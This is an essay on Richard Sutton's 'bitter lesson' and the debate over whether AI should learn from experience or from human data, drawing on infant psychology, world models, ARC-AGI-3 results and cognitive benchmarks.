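A network can do better than the people it learned from. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained one on chess games between players with ratings of up to 1,000, and it reached a rating of about 1,500 when they made it favour its most probable moves. This can happen because weak players make different mistakes. If 40% of them find the best move in some position and the rest split evenly among six bad ones, each bad move has a probability of 10%, so a network that picks the most probable move will always find the best one. This works only if the right answer is already the most common one in the data, so it wouldn't help with a theorem that nobody has proved.

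In 2026 Sutton told Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, that language models are "both a positive example and a negative example" of the lesson. They are a positive example because they allowed the use of far more computation, and a negative one because the internet is finite. This describes them better than either side's slogan does, but the negative half is still a forecast. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of research and needn't hold for the next 70. If so, we can't conclude from the lesson alone that language models will lose to other methods.

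### The "era of experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, describe two recent eras of AI and propose a third. In the era of simulation, systems like AlphaZero learned by trial and error but could do only one kind of task, with exact rules and a clear reward. In the era of human data, language models could do many tasks but could not discover knowledge for themselves, as the earlier systems had. The era of experience is supposed to combine the range of language models with the earlier systems' ability to discover knowledge.

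They want four changes:

- An agent should learn continuously over months or years, and not treat each conversation as a fresh start.
- It should act in the world through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through text.
- Its rewards should come from the consequences of what it does.
- It should develop its own ways of reasoning, which may not resemble human language.

Rewards matter most to Silver and Sutton's argument. Developers often train language models on the judgments of people who compare answers, and Silver and Sutton say this limits how well a model can perform, because it can't learn a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. The alternative is to learn from consequences. In their example, someone eats a cake and says whether it was tasty, whereas an expert who only reads the recipe has to judge in advance whether it looks good. The agent can learn from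 the eater's report even though it comes from a person.

A single measurement makes a poor goal for an assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting users shape the goal. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user became unhappy with the results, the system would adjust the reward. They admit that this doesn't guarantee that the system will do what people want.

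They also argue that human text contains human mistakes. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits, and it would have needed experiments to discover the mistake. That is true, but the people who gave up such ideas also began by learning what their culture believed, and then tested it. Patel wants language models to do roughly the same.

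The essay is milder than Sutton's interviews. It says that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is a sufficient foundation, and a footnote adds that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". Its main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind built AlphaProof around a language model. The system started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, so it drew on human data as well as experience.

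### Can text be a starting point?

Patel replied in October 2025 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He thinks imitation and trial and error work well together. He borrows a comparison between text and fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, one of the designers of AlexNet. Fossil fuels will run out, but nobody could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Similarly, in his view, a model needs human text before it can learn much from rewards.

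A common way of training on checkable problems shows why. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward *r*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the simplest version, training makes an answer more or less probable according to

*A* = *r* − average *r*

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. The right answers get an *A* of 0.75 and become more probable, while the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less probable. If all eight are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing. A network with random weights would almost never produce a right answer to learn from. If it chooses among 50,000 tokens at each step, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷.

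AlphaGo Zero could start with random weights because somebody wins every game of Go, however badly both sides play. Most problems don't provide a reward so easily. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a language model by reinforcement learning without giving it worked solutions to copy. The model's score on an American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Silver and Sutton rightly cite DeepSeek's work as a success for learning from experience, but the model could learn from its successes only because it had already learned from text how to solve some of the problems.

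Sutton told Patel that starting with human knowledge needn't be bad in principle but "has always turned out to be bad" in practice. He suggested, while admitting that he was speculating, that researchers get locked into that approach. AlphaGo, which started from human games, is a counterexample. In its second game against Lee Sedol, it played a move that commentators took for a mistake and that its own network predicted a human would almost never choose, so its training on human games hadn't prevented it from finding such a move. DeepMind's researchers didn't get locked in either, since they soon dropped the human games.

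Patel agrees with Sutton that models learn far less efficiently than animals do, and that a right-or-wrong reward provides only about one bit of information for an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Sutton's solution is for an agent to learn from everything it senses, by predicting what will happen next and correcting itself. Language models do something quite close to this with text, but the agent would learn from the world and never stop. Patel also expects that if language models are the first to reach human-level intelligence, their successors will follow Sutton's plan.

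Since that exchange, AI systems that started from human text have proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Sutton had objected that a right answer may not show that a model can generalise, because nobody knows what is in its training text. That objection doesn't apply to these results, because nobody had published a solution that a model could have copied. The results are consistent with his view that maths is a special case, although it is turning out to be a large special case.

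Sutton has become more generous about such systems. In a June 2026 talk, The Decoder reports, he described AlphaProof and Claude Code, a programming agent built on a language model, as capable of "true creativity and true discovery". He now criticizes models that produce new ideas without a way to tell which are good. A proof checker or a software test can provide that evaluation.

There is some evidence that models need this outside help. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), Jain had models from two leading families try 86 competition problems eight times each. The eight attempts included the right answer far more often than the model could pick it out, and the gap was wider in more capable models. In most sciences, checking an answer takes an experiment. Bao, Wu and colleagues reached the conclusion in the title of *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*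 (2026) by asking scientists to judge ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The invitations covered 121,640 recent preprints, and 6,749 scientists took part. But people aren't neutral judges of ideas that contradict their own work, and the study offers little evidence about what a model could do if it could test its ideas in a laboratory.

### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left the company that employed them both and founded Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab's aim as AI that learns in real time from experience instead of from large datasets. They eventually want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, the power a brain uses. Silver now works on a similar idea at another company, Ineffable Intelligence.

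Sutton's interview with Sequoia Capital later that year was partly a sales pitch, since he had been talking to the hosts about investing. He called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, but said fluent use of language is only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He gave no way of measuring this, so the figure mainly reflects his priorities.

One of the hosts asked whether developers could make up for the shortage of text with artificial data. Sutton called that "a big mistake", because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. Javed added that people have to decide which artificial data is useful. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, developers would first have to hire experts to work out what data it needed. The host answered that several companies had trained self-driving cars mostly in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers had to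 correct the simulation whenever it differed from the road, and that an agent should learn and correct its own simulation.

He and Sutton admit that current algorithms can't do this, because learning from one new example at a time tends to overwrite old knowledge. They propose two remedies. First, the system learns a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. Second, it keeps adding new units with random weights and retains the useful ones, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with. Sutton and colleagues published a version of the second idea in *Nature* in 2024. Javed thinks developers would have to train a language model from scratch with these methods rather than simply add them to an existing one.

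Sutton also claimed that nobody in AI has built a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. His essay with Silver cites a counterexample, MuZero, which learned how Atari games and board games work and used this to plan its moves. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions, such as the idea of taking a flight to another city. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, because MuZero planned one move at a time.

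### Infants and squirrels

Sutton often supports his case with psychology. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) reports that at a talk in Singapore he showed a video of an infant crawling around and examining toys. When Patel said that children learn by imitation, Sutton answered, "No, of course not." He said that psychologists recognise basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. He also thinks that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is "a small veneer".

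He knows this field well, since temporal-difference learning came partly from experiments on animals. The evidence supports him on very young infants. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported that they had tested 106 infants repeatedly in their first nine weeks and found no sign that the infants copied gestures such as sticking out the tongue. But infants soon begin to imitate. In a 1988 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching a panel with his forehead. A week later two-thirds of them did the same, while none of the infants who hadn't seen it did.

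Some animals imitate too. A young white-crowned sparrow memorises an adult's song and practises until its own song matches. In 1965 Masakazu Konishi showed that birds that had heard the song but were deafened before they began to practise never sang normally. So these birds need both an example to copy and trial and error, because nobody can show them how to move the muscles that produce the sound. Even squirrels seem to learn from each other. In 1980 Peter Weigl and Elinor Hanson found that red squirrels learned to open hickory nuts efficiently sooner if they had watched an experienced squirrel do it.

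Sutton's best argument, which he made to Sequoia Capital, is that you can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not how to move the mouth to say it. Javed added that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train a robot by imitation. It hardly matters for a language model, because the model outputs words, and the text it is trained on contains other people's words.

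Patel also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to what all animals do. A comment on the forum post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* suggests that the two were talking past each other, because Sutton's model of intelligence is an infant and Patel's is a scientist. The last few years count against Sutton's order of priorities, at least for engineers, because language models have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, even though they can't climb a tree or get into a bird feeder.

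It's also odd that Sutton argues from how animals learn, since "The Bitter Lesson" warned against building in "how we think we think". He told Patel that he sees himself as a "classicist" who looks to what people have always thought about the mind. His standard agent is itself a theory of the mind, with four parts: one chooses actions, another estimates how well things are going, another works out the current situation, and the last predicts what actions will lead to.

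Sutton can reply that he builds in only the machinery for learning and leaves the contents to the agent, as his essay recommends. His design, summarised in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), fits that description because the agent has to create its own abstractions and every part of it keeps learning. He also says that animals are a source of inspiration and not a constraint. But a theory about which machinery to build in can also be wrong. Some developers have trained language models to solve hard maths problems without a component Sutton considers essential, the one that estimates how well things are going. By his essay's own standard, the better design is the one that keeps improving with more computation, and we can't find out which one that is by studying animals.

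## Can theories of the mind help build the next systems?

Sutton looks to animals for the mechanisms of learning, and so do Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026). *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* proposes a complete design based largely on how infants learn. They share Sutton's complaint that today's models learn essentially nothing once people start using them. Engineers collect the data, choose the training methods and decide when to switch from one method to the next. A toddler with a new toy makes such decisions without help, and may try the toy out, watch another child or listen to a parent.

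Other researchers want to give machines symbolic tools, a model of how the world works, or the knowledge that babies seem to have. Each proposal implies that scaling alone will fall short somewhere, and we can now check some of those predictions.

### Observation, action and a controller

Dupoux and colleagues divide learning into two kinds. System A learns by observation and builds a model that predicts what it will observe next. Babies learn a lot this way before they can do much else. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months, after seeing mostly people, they have lost this ability with monkeys. Language models learn by observation in the first stage of their training. System B learns by acting and finding out what happens, as a child does when learning to walk. Its counterpart in AI is reinforcement learning.

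System A cannot choose its own data, and it has trouble telling causes from coincidences. System B needs a huge number of attempts to learn. In the proposed design, System A supplies a compact description of the world and predicts the results of actions, so System B can simulate actions before taking them. System B directs the eyes and hands towards whatever System A can learn most from.

A controller, System M, switches between them. It receives only a few summary signals, such as how uncertain System A is or how wrong its last prediction was, and opens or closes the connections between the parts. The brain does something similar during sleep, when it shuts out the senses, disconnects the muscles and replays memories. Dupoux and colleagues think System M should be fixed from the start, as a table of rules for when to explore, plan and act.

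They don't try to write that table themselves. They would leave it to an outer search modelled on evolution. An artificial genome *φ* determines the rules of System M and the initial state of the other two systems:

*A*₀, *B*₀, *M* = Init(*φ*)

The agent then lives a simulated life, in which experience changes A and B step by step:

*A*ᵢ₊₁, *B*ᵢ₊₁ = Update(*M*, *A*ᵢ, *B*ᵢ, environment)

When the life ends, a fitness measure scores it, and the search adjusts *φ* to raise the score. People write the fitness measure and the simulated environments and leave most of the rest to computation, largely in line with the bitter lesson. But the division into three systems is still a theory of the mind that the designers built in.

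The search would take a lot of computation, because it needs millions of data points and each one is a whole life. Suppose a childhood lasts a year, with ten waking hours a day, and the agent learns from one observation per second. One childhood would then contain about 13 million observations, and a million childhoods would contain 13 trillion, about nine times the number of tokens used to train Chinchilla. Each observation would also take far more computation than a token. Dupoux and colleagues say that researchers have mostly studied such searches on fairly simple problems, and that fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

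### Objects, space and causes

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that babies are born with some knowledge of objects, space, number and other agents, which she calls core knowledge. In 1985 she, Renée Baillargeon and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards towards a box, hiding it. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped, as if they expected the box to still be there and to be solid. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), a collection of tests for AI, bases some of its tasks on this research and says that babies couldn't get such principles just by associating what they see. However, a five-month-old has been awake for about 1,500 hours, so the experiment alone doesn't show that the knowledge is inborn.

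An engineer may not care where early knowledge comes from. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, point out that it can speed up later learning whatever its source. They wanted machines to start with a basic grasp of how objects move and what people want, and then to learn by building causal models out of reusable parts rather than only by finding patterns.

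Their best example is Frostbite, one of the Atari games in DeepMind's 2015 experiment, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After 924 hours of play, DeepMind's network scored less than a tenth as much as a professional who had practised for about two hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice. Later versions of the network nearly caught up, but only with far more practice than a person needs. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while the network would have to train again.

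A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because people come to Frostbite with years of other experience and the network started from scratch. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that a machine has to bring knowledge to a new task if it is to learn like a person. They left open how much of that knowledge should be built in.

General methods have since closed part of the gap. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that learned 26 Atari games from two hours of play each. Its median score was slightly above human level, although it still did badly at Frostbite. It learned its own model of each game, without a built-in concept of objects.

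### World models and hybrids

A world model is a system's internal model of how things behave, which it can use to predict the results of its actions. LeCun left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, to develop such models. In his design, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), a network learns to predict a compact summary of the missing parts of a video instead of every pixel. It can therefore learn that a car is about to turn left without predicting the reflections in the windows. Transformer reports that a robot using one version followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

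Marcus (2025), in *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, attributes many of language models' failures to the lack of a proper world model. He gives the example of chess, where the models make illegal moves however many games they have been trained on. He recommends building basic concepts such as time, space and causality into AI systems. He also wants hybrids in which a neural network gives quick, intuitive answers and a symbolic program reasons slowly, step by step. He thinks such hybrids may well surpass pure scaling by the end of the decade.

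Marcus has been largely right about hybrids, since the best systems of late 2026 routinely use symbolic tools. They write and run programs, and in mathematics they check their work with a proof checker. But people made these tools for programmers and mathematicians, and the tools contain no theory of how people think. The networks learned to use them through further training. Developers were also using more computation for that training, so we can't tell how much of the systems' success is due to the tools.

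### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

If language models have no world model and learn nothing after training, they should do badly in an unfamiliar world whose rules they have to discover. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple turn-based games, tests this. The games come without instructions, and the designers tried to make them depend only on core knowledge. Dupoux and colleagues recommend a similar test, counting how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game.

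The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which compares the number of moves on each level:

score = (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the AI scores only 1%. The scores rose very quickly in 2026:

| Month | Model | Test conditions | Score |
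|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best at the time | Official | 0.37% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Model keeps its earlier reasoning | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Official, with notes the model chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Model keeps its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In December, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%. Anyone who concluded in March that scaled-up language models couldn't do such tasks was proved wrong within six months.

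Much of the improvement came from better memory. The official test program discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise it when it became too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, who created the tests, as accepting such settings because they weren't made for these games. A psychologist might have predicted that players who forget their earlier reasoning will play badly, but the settings that addressed the problem were already available to any customer.

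These results also show that models can learn some things in use. They worked out the rules of each game while playing it, even though their weights stayed the same. It's still unclear whether notes and summaries are enough for a job that takes months to learn.

Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. Marcus, and Lake and colleagues, had wanted machines to build models like this, but there is no sign that anybody programmed these in. By contrast, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was given a hand-made program of strategies. As Sutton would have expected, the program helped the model score 97.1% on a game the program's makers knew, but the model scored 0% on one they didn't.

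Some of the progress may come from training on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game that combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Lake and colleagues' reply about Frostbite can now be used to defend such training against the charge that it is an unfair advantage. A language model may draw on its training in a new game if people may draw on years of experience.

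### Comparisons on equal data

To find out whether a design from psychology is better than a general method, researchers would have to give both the same data and computation, and few have tried. Aw, Kotar and colleagues come closest in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026). They trained networks on 868 hours of video, about three months of waking life, recorded from the viewpoint of 34 young children.

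Their own network, BabyZWM, receives two frames of video less than half a second apart. It gets all of the first frame but only a tenth of the second, in scattered patches, and has to fill in the rest. Training reduces the average of

‖*f*₂ − *f̂*₂‖²

where *f*₂ is the real second frame and *f̂*₂ is the network's guess. The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the network uses the few patches of the second mainly to work out what has moved. After training, the researchers can test what it knows by altering a patch. Suppose they shift one patch of a cup, and the network predicts that the rest of the cup will move too but the table won't. It has then picked out the cup as an object, although nobody labelled any objects for it.

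BabyZWM judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. It also scored close to 100% on most tests of what happens when a hand moves one or two objects, for example by pulling one out from under the other. V-JEPA 2, a network of LeCun's type, did about as well on those tests after training on its usual data, more than a million hours of video. It did worse when Aw and colleagues trained it on the children's video. So the choice of design mattered much more when data was scarce.

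BabyZWM did nearly as well after training on just 132 hours of video from a single child. When the researchers gave it the same amount of each pair of frames, but split equally between the two frames, their method of querying it worked far less well. This suggests that much of the benefit came from separating appearance from movement.

The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because Aw and colleagues had written a small program for each task to get answers out of BabyZWM. When they used a simpler method that works on any of the networks, BabyZWM still did better than V-JEPA 2 and another general vision network, DINOv3, at tracking movement and judging depth, but did worse than DINOv3 at finding objects. Nobody seems to have compared the networks using the same data, computation and method of getting answers.

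This experiment also gives little support to the idea that much knowledge is inborn. Aw and colleagues built in a training task and ways of querying the network, which learned about objects from the video. They point out that a search could find even these built-in parts, perhaps as evolution did, which would make them a product of the bitter lesson. However, they didn't test whether BabyZWM predicts that a hidden object will go on existing, which was the subject of the 1985 experiment.

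*The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) proves that, for an idealised learner, knowing the right concepts makes up for a shortage of data, but that this advantage disappears when data is abundant.

Theories of the mind can also help a small model predict people better than a much larger one. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) presents CORE, a model that combines old ideas about associative memory and learning from mistakes with recent ones from machine learning. It predicted human choices better than a network that had been trained to model human cognition and had about 100,000 times as many parameters. CORE would be useful for simulating human behaviour with little compute. But it has no mechanism for planning, so it isn't a design for a system that solves hard problems.

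### Does it matter how much data a machine needs?

Children learn from far less data than machines do, which is the best reason for engineers to take an interest in psychology. Entrants to the BabyLM competitions haven't closed this gap for language, and there is a similar gap in driving. Transformer's reporter had to log 50 supervised hours in Florida to qualify for a licence, which would be 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Since people learn from so much less data, a far more efficient way of learning must exist.

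Evolution gives children a head start, but that head start can't be a huge store of facts. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would take up about 750 megabytes on a computer, and it has to specify the whole body. GPT-3's weights take up about 350,000 megabytes. Whatever babies are born with must therefore be compact, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find it by search or by studying infants. Children show that a better learning method exists, but psychologists can describe what children know at each age much better than how they learn it.

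Learning efficiently may also matter less to a company than to a child. Every person has to learn to drive separately, but Waymo can copy what its system has learned to every car, so the system has to learn each lesson only once. As long as data and computation keep growing, buying more of both may be a better plan than waiting decades for a theory of learning.

That reply doesn't work where nobody can buy the data. Only a few hundred people may have a rare disease, and a household robot has to learn one particular kitchen without making thousands of damaging mistakes. Even where data is plentiful, a large gain in data efficiency would be valuable. If a company's supply of useful data grows tenfold every four years, a method that needs only a tenth as much puts it four years ahead, at least until its competitors copy the method.

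### Psychology as a source of tests

Cognitive scientists can help developers without designing anything, by measuring what their systems can do. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, which includes speech, text and movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
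- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning
- problem solving
- social cognition

They would give private tests of each faculty to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do, even if its average is excellent.

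Their framework covers what a system achieves, not how, so one can use it without choosing between symbols and networks. But it assumes that a list of human faculties is a good guide to machines. Burnell and colleagues admit that some of the faculties may not matter in AI and that machines may have others that people lack. They also found few good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They recommend testing a whole system, including its tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores on the same games show how much that choice can matter.

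In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether models answer as people do. They converted 258 published experiments on common sense into a single format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of the questions, such as how much blame somebody deserves for an accident with several causes, have no correct answer. They measured the match with *R*², the square of the correlation between a model's average answers and people's. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 with pictures and 0.43 with video. When they compared one half of the human participants with the other, *R*² was above 0.9 for all three.

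Larger models matched people better, which weakens the case that human-like judgement needs a different design. But the match improved much more slowly than scores in maths and programming, perhaps because developers can train models on checkable problems in those subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best models, matched people least well on physical reasoning, with an average *R*² of only 0.24 on video. Spelke and Marcus might have expected this weakness, although the model may simply have trouble identifying what happens in a video, and newer models may do better.

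Neither greater ability on Gemini's part nor unreliable human data explains why its answers differed from people's. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their answers matched the original participants' with an *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

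A poor match with people isn't always a fault. A driverless car should be able to predict when a pedestrian will misjudge a gap in the traffic, but it shouldn't misjudge the gap itself. Psychologists' experiments are more useful to developers for finding specific weaknesses, because they usually change one thing at a time. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that can work out what somebody wants but not how much effort getting it will take. Its developers could then train it to estimate effort, whatever they think about how people do it.
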